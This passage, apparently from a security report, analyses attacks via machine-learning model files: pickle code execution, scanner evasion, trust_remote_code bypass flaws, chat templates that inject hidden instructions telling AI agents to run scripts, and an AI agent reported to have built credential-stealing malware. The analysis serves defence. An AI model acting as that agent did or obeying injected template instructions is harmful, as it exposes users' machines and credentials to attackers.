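The clearest sign that names matter is that, with the protection off, 44 people worried about the Keras setting and only 28 about the PyTorch one, though both allow a file to run arbitrary code. `safe_mode=False` sounds like a warning, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about what to load. The survey can't prove that the name caused the difference, because it didn't test the same loader under two names. In the PyTorch question with the protection on, respondents also read that they would have to get the model's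 code separately, possibly from someone else, which may have made them less comfortable. The respondents were 53 volunteers, so the exact percentages would probably change in a larger sample.

### Models that the strict loader refuses

Strict loaders can reject models that people use, and Kellas and colleagues measured how common such models were on Hugging Face. Of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered models only as pickle, they could analyse 1,426. They used a tool called fickling to list the functions and classes in each file without running it, then compared these with PyTorch's default list of allowed functions and classes. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed something that was not on the list. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

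Only 36 functions and classes accounted for all the refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. PyTorch could add some of them to the default list, but attackers could then use them too, even in programs that don't need them.

Library developers often turn `weights_only` off as a shortcut. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this explicitly in its loading function because its models use functions outside PyTorch's list. One flair model, which finds names in English text, has had over a million downloads. Its users call flair and never see PyTorch's setting, so the safer default in version 2.6 does not protect them. Kellas and colleagues established that this model was harmless by reviewing its operations and then flair's source code, which few users would do for every download.

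A library can also register its own classes as safe. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents a function that does this for Megatron Core, the company's library for training large models. Registering classes takes more work than turning the protection off, because developers must know exactly what their files contain.

Loading code in other libraries has also caused vulnerabilities. Cherny reported that NVIDIA's NeMo ran an attacker's code without warning when a user imported a malicious model. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (July 2026) disclosed a similar flaw in a popular collection of image models. A company that has upgraded PyTorch therefore still needs to check how each library built on it loads files.

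### PickleBall's policy for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall so that users would have no reason to turn protection off. It analyses each library's source code to work out a separate list for that library, whereas PyTorch has one list for everyone. A genuine model from the flair library, for example, should contain only objects that flair's own code defines, and restoring them should take only a predictable set of functions.

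In the example from the discussion of pickle, a library restored its tensors with a function named `read_weights_to_tensor`. For a model class from that library, the analysis runs as follows:

1. Start with the model class. It has no `__reduce__` method, so permit files to import it, and look up the types of its attributes.
2. One attribute is a tensor, whose class does have a `__reduce__` method. That method returns `read_weights_to_tensor`, so permit files to import and call this function.
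3. The function's argument is a piece of text, which needs no permission. No types remain, so the policy is complete.

PickleBall then replaces the standard pickle loader and enforces the policy. It keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call, because many classes only need to exist in memory. Python lets programs add attributes to objects as they run, so the analysis can miss something that a harmless model needs. When a file refers to a function or class outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded this way even though the policy had missed some of their leftover training settings.

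The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It blocked all 84 attacks and correctly loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every attack but loaded only 157 benign models. The 95 it refused were all the benign models from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO). PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 but failed on two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepted. Most of PickleBall's failures were YOLO models that refer to the same code under inconsistent names, which better engineering might fix.

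PickleBall added an average of 2.62% to loading time compared with a version of pickle written in Python. Most programs use a faster version written in C, so the slowdown in ordinary use would be greater. Generating a policy took between 9 and 30 seconds per library, and a developer needs to repeat it only when the library changes. For five of the 16 libraries, the researchers first had to edit the source code by hand because their analysis tool could not handle some of Python's features.

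PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but they were not a demanding test. Scanners had already found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. The models imported functions that no sensible policy would permit, and none had been designed to attack PickleBall using only what its policies allow.

### When a permitted function is powerful

Models from 12 of the 16 libraries called just two functions while loading, but every PickleBall policy permitted at least 61. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions, or give them unexpected arguments, to produce an unintended effect. Security researchers call this code reuse, and it has a long history in other kinds of software. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on PyTorch's restricted loader.

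Keras's first allowlist admitted only trusted modules, as its developers intended. But one trusted function could change global settings and another could load a model, and an attacker could combine them to do everything the list was supposed to prevent.

An allowlist checks names, but the harm depends on what a function can do with the arguments it receives. A function that builds a tensor from numbers can do little else, whatever the file passes to it. A function that opens any file or downloads from any address gives the attacker that ability. The most dangerous kind finds and calls other functions by name, because allowing it lets a file call any function in Python, including those not on the list. Attribute lookup is nearly as dangerous, as the Skops flaw showed, because Python's objects link to the modules that define them. PickleBall and PyTorch's loader both forbid chains of such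 lookups.

PyTorch's list is easier to defend because it contains little besides tensors. Keras has to restore whole models, which requires many more functions, and each needs to be reviewed for everything it could do in combination with the others. Google's security team told the Milan researchers that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". That may be too pessimistic for a format limited to a fixed set of layers, but it is hard to dispute for one that lets developers bring their own code.

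### Running the loader in isolation

PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the project's security policy, advises people to run untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine, where the operating system or the virtualisation software sets the limits rather than Python. If the sandbox has no network connection, the attacker's code can't send anything out, whichever function it exploited to start running. The sandbox also contains attacks that a list of functions can't address, such as memory corruption. A cap on memory and running time keeps a file that stalls the loader from affecting other programs.

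Isolation works best for a short task with a simple result. The company with the support assistant could open a stranger's pickle file in a virtual machine that has no network access, passwords or other data, convert the model to safetensors, copy out that one file and delete the machine. Malicious code might run during the conversion, but there would be nothing for it to steal. It could still tamper with the weights saved in the new file, and the safetensors loader would accept them.

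A model in service is harder to isolate because the serving program needs the users' questions and a network connection to answer them, and the assistant may also need the company's documents. If an attacker uses a malicious model file to take over that program, a sandbox can protect the company's other machines, but the attacker can still read every conversation that passes through the assistant.

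## Scanners on model hubs, and what developers do with their warnings

Few users will set up a virtual machine for every model they want to try. A hub can do some of the checking for them by scanning each file on upload and displaying the result. This requires no cooperation from the model's publisher and no code changes by users.

### Static and dynamic scanning

A static scanner reads a model file without loading it. For a pickle file, it reads through the instructions, notes every function or class that `GLOBAL` or `STACK_GLOBAL` would import, and checks the names against its lists. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes the company's tool, which displays the imports next to each file on the hub and highlights any that look suspicious.

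A scanner would find one import in the earlier example file, `read_weights_to_tensor`, which restores a tensor. A scanner with only a denylist would pass the file, as it would pass any unlisted function, harmful or not, while one that flags every unfamiliar name would raise a false alarm. Some tools try to avoid both errors by examining the code itself. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the code inside model files is often harmless, so the scanner from the security company JFrog analyses what the code would do.

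A dynamic scanner loads the file in isolation and records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. ModelTracer, a research tool, raises an alert if loading a model starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. It doesn't have to identify which Python function the attacker chose, because many functions lead to the same few system calls. But *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) points out that running every model takes more computation than reading it, and that a scanner observes only what happens during the test. Malicious code can check whether it is in a virtual machine and do nothing if it is.

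### Hugging Face's scanners and labels

Hugging Face runs its own pickle scanner and ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. It adds results from Protect AI and JFrog. Pradhan and colleagues also found results from VirusTotal, which submits a file to dozens of antivirus engines. Scanning starts whenever someone changes a repository or visits its page, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and can take a few minutes. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If the scanners disagree, the hub shows the most severe verdict, and one unsafe file triggers a warning for the whole repository.

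*4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 1, 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The company flags anything that could run code, whatever its purpose, so these figures don't show how many models are malicious. MalHug, a research project that looked specifically for malicious models, found 91 after scanning about 760,000.

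### Eleven test files

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether Hugging Face's scanners would detect the attacks they had discovered on Keras and Skops. With the company's permission, they uploaded their six demonstration files several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public. Each file opened a command shell, which the researchers did not try to disguise. For comparison, they added five Keras models, some with a Lambda layer.

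| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hub's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, outside function used as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, file turns safe mode off | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer (HDF5) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer (`.keras`) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, unchecked attribute | No issue | "Not a model" | Safe |
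| Skops, misleading module name | No issue | "Not a model" | Safe |
| Malicious pickle named `.skops` | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer (both formats) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer (both formats) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV reported no issue with any file, which is unsurprising for a general antivirus program. Hugging Face's pickle scanner classified all eleven files as "not a pickle", although one of them was a pickle with the extension `.skops`. When the researchers uploaded the same file with other extensions, the scanner flagged it as `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5` and `.onnx` but missed it as `.json` and `.keras`.

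The hub labelled four of the seven malicious files unsafe. Three of those four were detected by only one of the two commercial scanners, so using several scanners helped, but it also produced more false alarms. The hub labelled both models with Lambda layers unsafe, although the layers did nothing. Protect AI's "suspicious" verdict fits its policy of flagging any code, but JFrog wrongly reported that the layers contained malicious code, even though its scanner analyses code specifically to avoid such errors.

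The two Skops files received a "Safe" label because none of the scanners supported the format, which Hugging Face had introduced in 2022 as a secure way to share models. Users would be better off with no label than with this one, because many trust scanning. In the team's survey, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with built-in scanners. The test covers too few files to give a general detection rate, and the companies may have fixed some of the errors since it was done in 2025.

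### Functions that nobody listed

No denylist can be complete, because Python's standard library and the packages people install contain too many functions for anyone to review them all. Hugging Face warns that its scan is "not 100% foolproof" and says that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, without actively auditing Python packages.

Kellas and colleagues built two pickle files to demonstrate the problem. The first used functions missing from the denylist of ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, to write to a file of the attacker's choice. ModelTracer also missed this file, because it doesn't treat file writes as a sign of malice. The second ran a system command with a function that is on ModelScan's denylist, but reached it through a trusted PyTorch module that imports it. ModelScan missed this file because it checked only the trusted module's name. ModelTracer detected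 the attack, but only after the command had run.

The researchers also ran ModelScan and ModelTracer on the models they had used to test PickleBall. ModelScan detected 75 of the 84 malicious models and flagged 16 of the 252 harmless ones. Five of the nine it missed used functions that weren't on its denylist, and three loaded more malicious content from elsewhere once they were running. It missed the ninth because it stopped reading at the first instruction that ends a pickle program, and the malicious part came later. ModelTracer raised no false alarms but missed 40 malicious models, often because they read or wrote files without making any of the system calls on its list.

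An attacker can also search for unlisted functions systematically. An earlier project, PickleCloak, searched popular libraries for functions that could run code and built 57 malicious files from them. When Pradhan and colleagues tested these files, the open-source scanner PickleScan detected seven and ModelScan detected none. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked all 57.

Attackers have evaded scanners outside the laboratory too. ReversingLabs, a security company, found malicious code in two Hugging Face models that the hub's scanners had not flagged as unsafe. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes the company's researcher Zanki as saying that denylists were "not scalable or adaptable as known threats morph". Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the firm placed a malicious pickle file in a test repository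 on the hub and that no scanner detected it. Trail of Bits was announcing a rival scanner, but its result agrees with those of the academic researchers.

### PickleBench

In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues published PickleBench, a much larger test with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless models. To make the malicious ones, they took 1,000 popular text-generation models from Hugging Face and altered each in three ways:

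- **Extra package:** the model file calls a function from a published Python package that can run code. The victim has to install the package first.
- **Bundled module:** the attacker distributes a Python module with the model, and the model file calls a function in it.
- **Replaced class:** the attacker persuades the victim to install a package that replaces a standard Python class. The model file then uses this class, which allowlists trust.

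The extra-package and bundled-module attacks also require the victim to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader. An attacker could ask for this in the model's documentation without arousing much suspicion, because some legitimate publishers do the same.

The researchers tested five tools. The table shows how many models each one flagged or refused to load.

| Tool | Extra package (of 1,000) | Bundled module (of 1,000) | Replaced class (of 1,000) | Harmless models (of 3,000) |
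|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan raised no false alarms, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers had excluded any model flagged by Hugging Face's scanners, which include versions of these two tools. The thousand models for each attack also contain only 20 different malicious payloads, so they are not independent trials. A scanner that looks only at imports will usually catch nearly all of the models for a given attack or none.

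Fickling, the Trail of Bits tool, accepts only imports on its allowlist. It detected every attack but also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so a hub could hardly use its warnings as they stand.

ModelTracer did best overall, detecting 89% of the malicious models in PickleBench without a false alarm. It had detected only 52% in the test by Kellas and colleagues, where more of the attacks read or wrote files and fewer started programs or opened connections, the actions ModelTracer looks for. ModelTracer is also easier to deceive than its score in the table suggests. When the researchers added a check for virtual machines to a replaced-class attack, only Fickling, of the ten scanners, still flagged the model.

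The replaced-class attack got past PyTorch's restricted loader in 961 of 1,000 cases because the loader checks a class's name but not whether someone has replaced the class. But the attack requires the victim to install the attacker's package, and hostile code in that package could do damage without any model. The attack is therefore better evidence against scanning only the model file than against the loader. It may also have limited reach, since Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 `requirements.txt` files, which list packages to install, in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

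The researchers also uploaded sample files to four hubs. On Hugging Face, the pickle scanner marked the extra-package and bundled-module attacks as suspicious but missed the replaced class. ClamAV, VirusTotal, Protect AI and JFrog missed all three. Hugging Face's scanner outperformed the open-source PickleScan because it combines a denylist with an allowlist and warns about any import that is on neither list. But this approach also led it to warn about the popular flair model that Kellas and colleagues had established was harmless. GitHub and ModelScope had no scanner for models, and OpenCSG had one but didn't scan the samples.

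### Why hubs should still scan

Scanners do far better against attackers who don't try to evade them. Pradhan and colleagues also tested 85 malicious models from MalHug's collection, and PickleScan and ModelScan each detected 84. Most of these models relied on functions that nearly every denylist includes. MalHug had used a scanner to find them, so the result is weak evidence of how scanners handle attacks that none has ever detected. Still, people had uploaded these models to a public hub, and a simple denylist would have caught almost all of them.

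Scanning also takes users little time. In the month before its April 2025 report, Protect AI answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, averaging about 8 milliseconds each. Large files can't be scanned that quickly, so most of the answers were presumably stored results. A hub can scan a file once and show the result to everyone who visits the page.

A hub can also improve its scanners without waiting for users to upgrade. In about six months, Protect AI received more than 200 reports of model-file vulnerabilities through a bug-bounty programme and used them to improve its scanner. The company says it was flagging models affected by the first Keras flaw before the flaw became public. The fix in Keras itself protected only people who installed the new version.

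### Flagged models in public code

A developer who loads a model by name may never open the page that shows the label. By mid-2024, Protect AI had pointed out that Hugging Face gave no warning when a program downloaded and loaded a flagged model.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, from October 2026, examines how often developers use flagged models. The researchers searched code on GitHub for the names of all 16,977 models that were in Protect AI's public database of security issues in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. They also found 657 flagged models in 1,239 Spaces, which are applications that run on Hugging Face, and 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from flagged ones.

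Protect AI flagged a widely used model for classifying the sentiment of text because its pickle file could run code when loaded. The model appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and other publishers have fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. One of the GitHub repositories belongs to activepieces, an automation tool whose developers publish container images built from code that uses the model.

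A flag marks a possible danger and doesn't prove malice. The flagged model with the most references in code is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The one with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, an image-recognition model from Ultralytics. Kellas and colleagues had used 51 models built with Ultralytics' YOLO software as examples of harmless models. The researchers acknowledge that a reference in code doesn't prove that anybody loads the model, but their search missed all private code and any programs that assemble a model's name while running.

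### A search for checks

The researchers then looked at what developers do between naming a flagged model and loading it. They searched for recurring patterns automatically, so they didn't have to decide in advance what to look for:

1. They selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out tests, and replaced the name of every flagged model with the same marker.
2. They turned each file into a graph. Its nodes represent parts of the program, such as function calls and conditions, and its links show how they connect, for example which call receives a value.
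3. They kept the parts of each graph connected to the marker and gave equivalent calls the same label, so that files with different variable names could match.
4. For each framework, an algorithm found the 50 most frequent pieces of graph that contained the marker.

This produced 809 patterns, or 195 after the researchers removed those that were part of a larger one. In the simplest, the program passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model. In others, the program first stores the name in a variable or passes it through a function that the developer wrote. In a final group, the program loads the model only if some condition is true.

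None of the patterns checked the model's origin or integrity. The conditions covered only practical matters, such as which model to load or whether a copy was already on the computer, though they would be a natural place to check a digest or signature.

The result shows that checking is uncommon among developers who use flagged models, though some of the 817 repositories may still perform a check. The method keeps only the most frequent patterns, so it would discard a check that only one or two developers had written. It would also miss a check in a separate deployment script.

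The researchers also looked for cases where a flagged model's weakness matched the way a program loaded it. They examined 554 such loading paths and counted 553 as vulnerable. In 533 of those, loading the file could run code. The program used a convenience function with no safeguard of its own, such as `pipeline` in Transformers, in 272 of these 533 cases. In the other 261, the developer had either turned off an available safeguard or left it unspecified.

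The figure of 553 probably overstates the danger, because a program that leaves these settings out may still be protected by the safer defaults in recent versions of PyTorch, Keras and Transformers. The danger is clearer where developers removed a protection themselves. In 48 of the Transformers paths, for instance, they had set `trust_remote_code=True`, which allows code from the model's repository to run.

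### Warnings at the point of download

If most developers never change the security settings, their protection depends on the defaults. Hugging Face's Datasets library, which downloads training data, can compare each file with a recorded digest. But its default setting, basic checks, skips this comparison to save time and doesn't confirm that the right number of files arrived. Developers who want the full check must set the `verification_mode` option, and the code in the study that used the library didn't set it.

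Turning on the full check by default would help protect developers from files altered after the publisher recorded the digest, but not from models that were already dangerous when uploaded. For those models, developers need to receive the scanner's verdict.

For ordinary software packages, commands such as `pip-audit` and `npm audit` compare a project's packages with published lists of vulnerabilities, and GitHub's Dependabot alerts developers to vulnerable ones. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reports that nothing equivalent warns a developer who loads a flagged model. The paper proposes adding a warning or an approval step to `hf_hub_download`, Hugging Face's download function. Programs that use Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other libraries rely on this function or similar ones from Hugging Face, so one change could reach many developers.

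An approval step would be harder to introduce than a warning, because it could stop automated systems that have no one to respond. If it had relied on the scanners that Digregorio and colleagues tested, it would also have interrupted people loading a harmless Lambda layer and let both malicious Skops files through. Developers who met many false alarms would probably look for a way to turn the step off, as flair's developers did with `weights_only`.

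## Configuration, templates and code that travel with the weights

A pickle scanner finds nothing in a repository without pickle files, but the files that accompany the weights can still run code or change the model's input. A configuration file can even make the framework fetch code from elsewhere.

| File or entry | What the software does with it | What a malicious version can do |
|---|---|---|
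| `config.json` | Sets the model's architecture and dimensions | Select different code for part of the model |
| `auto_map`, an entry in `config.json` | Points to Python classes in the repository | Run the publisher's code during loading |
| Tokenizer files | Split text into units and turn the model's output back into text | Change the text that goes in or comes out |
| Chat template | Arranges each conversation into the text the model reads | Add hidden instructions to a prompt |
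| Wrapper scripts and their settings | Build prompts and format answers | Change an answer after the model has produced it |

### Consent before custom code runs

Transformers already contains the code for common architectures, so a Llama model needs no Python from its repository. The publisher of a new architecture may have to supply code, and `auto_map` specifies which classes the library should use. By default, the library stops with an error instead of running this code. A user who accepts the risk can pass `trust_remote_code=True` to run it. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, has the same setting, and its error message links to the file so the user can read it first.

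The setting only asks for consent, and once a user agrees, the code runs with all of that user's permissions. The setting also has no effect on scripts that people run themselves. In spring 2026, a repository on Hugging Face received about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although its password-stealing program worked only if the victim started a script by hand. The security company HiddenLayer discovered the repository, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*.

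### Two ways around consent in Transformers

Pluto Security's own discovery, CVE-2026-4372, needed no script and no consent. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) covered the disclosure on June 4. An ordinary loading call could run an attacker's code with `trust_remote_code` off, in three steps:

1. Transformers copied every field from `config.json` into its own settings, including internal fields that no publisher was supposed to set.
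2. One internal field selects the code for attention, the operation that relates the words in a text to each other. If its value looked like the name of a repository, Transformers downloaded a package of optimised code, called a kernel, from that repository.
3. Transformers imported the package, and Python runs a package's code on import.

The developers had foreseen part of the problem. Transformers removed the internal field when saving a configuration and overwrote a similar public field when loading one, but it never checked the internal field on loading.

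Since version 5.3.0, released on March 4, Transformers ignores two internal fields in a downloaded configuration and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. Pluto Security criticises the first change because it relies on a denylist. The second is more robust because it also applies if an attacker finds another way to request a kernel.

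GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a public record of the flaw, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, starting with version 4.56.0 from August 2025, and says the attack worked only if the optional `kernels` package was installed. The narrower range is probably right, because the company traced the faulty code to a change in that version.

The `kernels` requirement greatly reduces the number of exposed machines. People downloaded vulnerable versions of Transformers about 232 million times before the fix, but downloaded `kernels` only about 1.7 million times in the same period. The smaller figure is the better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached, though Pluto Security may be right that `kernels` is most common on GPU servers and that these hold the most valuable credentials. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation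 in its assessment as of May 26.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of the first report. It listed the fix in one line of the release notes, among routine kernel changes and without a severity rating. The CVE appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The library read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the model's own `config.json` and let it override the user's `False`. The model's publisher could therefore enable remote code that the user had disallowed.

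### Three flaws in diffusers

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a report from the security company Zafran, explains how three CVEs bypassed the same setting in diffusers. The library loads a model in two stages. First, a download function reads the configuration, looks for custom code, checks for consent and fetches the remaining files. Then a second function reads the files from disk, works out again which code to use, and runs it. Only the first stage checked for consent, so an attacker had to make the second stage find code that the first had missed.

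| Flaw | How the code avoided the check | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44513 | The check searched the wrong repository, or never ran because the model was already on disk | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | The second stage turned an empty setting into a file name and ran any file with that name | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The publisher changed the repository between the check and the main download | 7.5 |

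*GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (OSV, 2026), Hugging Face's advisory for the first flaw, lists three variants. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and loaded its pipeline, the code that coordinates the model's parts, from another. The check looked for custom code only in the model's repository. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so diffusers skipped the download function, which contained the check.

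The second flaw was the easiest to exploit because the victim didn't have to choose any unusual option. According to GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026), the extra file could also supply a working pipeline, so the model behaved normally and its configuration contained nothing suspicious.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) classifies the third as CWE-367, the gap between check and use. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds to make the change, and the attack worked only if the victim was downloading files that weren't already on disk. Nobody could time that for a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could keep switching the malicious version on and off and catch a small share of the people downloading from it.

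One change in diffusers 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, fixed all three flaws. It moved the consent check into the function that loads all custom code, wherever it comes from. Advisories for the first two flaws followed in early May, and GCVE dates the record for the third to July 15. Zaban and Shani published the full details on July 27, almost three months after the fix was released.

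### Pinning a revision

Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a repository, and a program normally downloads the newest. Pinning a revision means requesting one version by its identifier, so that the program keeps downloading the files the user reviewed even if the publisher later changes them. Pinning would also have prevented the third diffusers flaw, because both requests would have returned the same version.

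Transformers tries to do something similar automatically. It records the version of the configuration it has read and uses that version for most later downloads. Zaban and Shani found that some loading paths lose this record before fetching the repository's Python code. If the publisher has changed the code in the meantime, the new code runs. This affects only users who have set `trust_remote_code=True`. The library prints a warning but doesn't wait for a response.

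A pin also covers only one repository. In the Transformers kernel flaw, the malicious configuration could name a second repository, where the attacker could change the code without changing the pinned model.

### Hidden instructions in five GGUF models

When someone asks the company's assistant a question, the serving program first runs the chat template, which combines the question with the company's instructions and any earlier messages, and adds markers that show who wrote each part. Publishers write templates in Jinja, a small language with conditions and variables. In an ordinary Jinja engine, a malicious template may be able to reach Python's own functions and run code. Transformers therefore uses a sandboxed engine that blocks such access, and the C++ programs that run GGUF files use a restricted engine that does not use Python.

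No template engine can stop a template from adding text to the conversation, because templates exist to do that. The model receives the result as one piece of text and cannot reliably distinguish an attacker's instruction from the company's.

On November 26, 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the malicious models had 2,428 downloads by November 27. The number of victims may be much lower, since one person can download a model several times and not everyone who downloads a model runs it.

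Two of the models, with 1,946 downloads between them, had a Windows remote-control program attached after the last tensor. GGUF loaders ignore anything there, whereas the safetensors library has rejected files with data there since its 2023 audit. The program did nothing until November 26, when the account changed the chat templates so that they instructed the model to begin every reply with a command. Anyone who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program. In one model, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

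The other three models targeted AI agents that can run commands. If a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

The restricted template engine worked as designed in all five cases but didn't stop the attacks, because the attackers only added text. `trust_remote_code` didn't apply, since the attack needed no Python code from the repository. An agent that asked before running a command would have given its user a chance to stop the script. Pinning would have helped a little. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies of the first two models from before November 26 contain the program but not the instruction that activates it.

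Researchers had warned about this kind of attack. Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues that tested such instructions on 18 models and four serving programs.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. On that day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama's model library under a different name, with 173 downloads. The German site identified it by comparing digests, without downloading the model. Comparing digests can reveal copies of a malicious file only after somebody has found the original.

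### Credential theft by an AI agent

On November 24, JFrog found another malicious model on Hugging Face, disguised as a fine-tuned Llama. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it.

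The repository offered three ways to run the same kind of malicious code, and a different built-in safeguard applied to each.

| Route | Safeguard | Who was still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| An `auto_map` entry pointing to malicious Python files | `trust_remote_code`, off by default | Users who had turned it on |
| Two malicious pickle files | PyTorch's restricted loader, on by default since version 2.6 | Users of older versions, or with the loader turned off |
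| A chat template that tried to reach Python functions | The sandboxed template engine in Transformers | Servers that use an ordinary Jinja engine |

The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that lets its servers write to Hugging Face might see nothing unusual in that traffic. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password.

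Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Up-to-date software with its default settings would have blocked all three routes. That protection depends on users keeping those settings, and some developers in the GitHub study of flagged models had changed them.

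### Unchanged weights with an altered wrapper

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August 2026, tests an attack that leaves the weights alone and splits its trigger between two companion files. One is the wrapper, a script that prepares prompts and formats answers. The other is a metadata file with the wrapper's settings. Each time the model produces an answer, the wrapper goes through these steps:

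1. It takes a marker hidden in its own text and combines it with a secret key to compute a digest. It then compares the digest with a value in the metadata.
2. It removes comments and surplus spaces from a copy of its own code, computes a second digest, and compares that with another value in the metadata.
3. If both match, it changes the answer. Otherwise it passes the answer on unaltered.

Someone who reads only the metadata sees two meaningless strings, and someone who reads only the wrapper can't tell whether its condition will ever be met. The researchers at the University of Central Florida tested the method on fifteen open and closed models. The trigger worked every time, as expected, because it is ordinary program logic and doesn't depend on the model.

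The changes were harmless stand-ins, such as an added banner or disclaimer, and they barely affected scores on most standard tests. Accuracy in classifying sentence sentiment, for example, fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. A company that checked a new model only by its test scores would probably not notice the changes.

For five of the models, the researchers measured how often the change still reached the user with a defence in place.

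| Defence | Changes that reached the user |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Inspecting the metadata | 73–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71–78% |
| PromptShield, which filters suspicious text | 68–76% |
| Signing the weights but not the wrapper or metadata | 75–82% |

A signature on the weights can't stop a wrapper it doesn't cover, so the last row isn't evidence of partial protection. The paper attributes results below 100% partly to differences in how the software displayed and processed answers, which probably explains the drop in that row.

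Signing only the weights leaves the companion files, such as the wrapper and metadata, open to tampering. If the signature covers the whole release, any change to those files after signing makes the check fail. The paper treats this as true by construction and does not test it experimentally.

The attack is less practical than its high success rates suggest. The secret key isn't in the published files, so somebody must place it on the machine where the wrapper runs. The victim must also run the attacker's wrapper, and an attacker whose script is already running could often do worse than add a banner. The paper rules out these worse attacks by assuming that the attacker can't run arbitrary code.

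### What an integrity check must cover

An integrity check should cover every file that the software reads or runs. For the company's assistant, this means the configuration, tokenizer, chat template, wrapper and any adapter, as well as the weights. If the configuration loads a kernel or pipeline from another repository, the check must also cover a fixed version of that code.

The check must also reject files that aren't on the manifest. The second diffusers flaw relied on an extra file not referenced in the configuration, so a program that checked only the digests of listed files would have accepted that repository.

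The company also has to update its own manifest whenever it edits the template. Otherwise, its engineers will get used to failed checks that have a harmless cause.

Even a complete check can't protect the company from a malicious publisher, and the November attackers could have signed everything they uploaded. An impostor who re-uploads Meta's model with a different wrapper is easier to catch, as long as Meta has signed the original release and the company requires Meta's signature.

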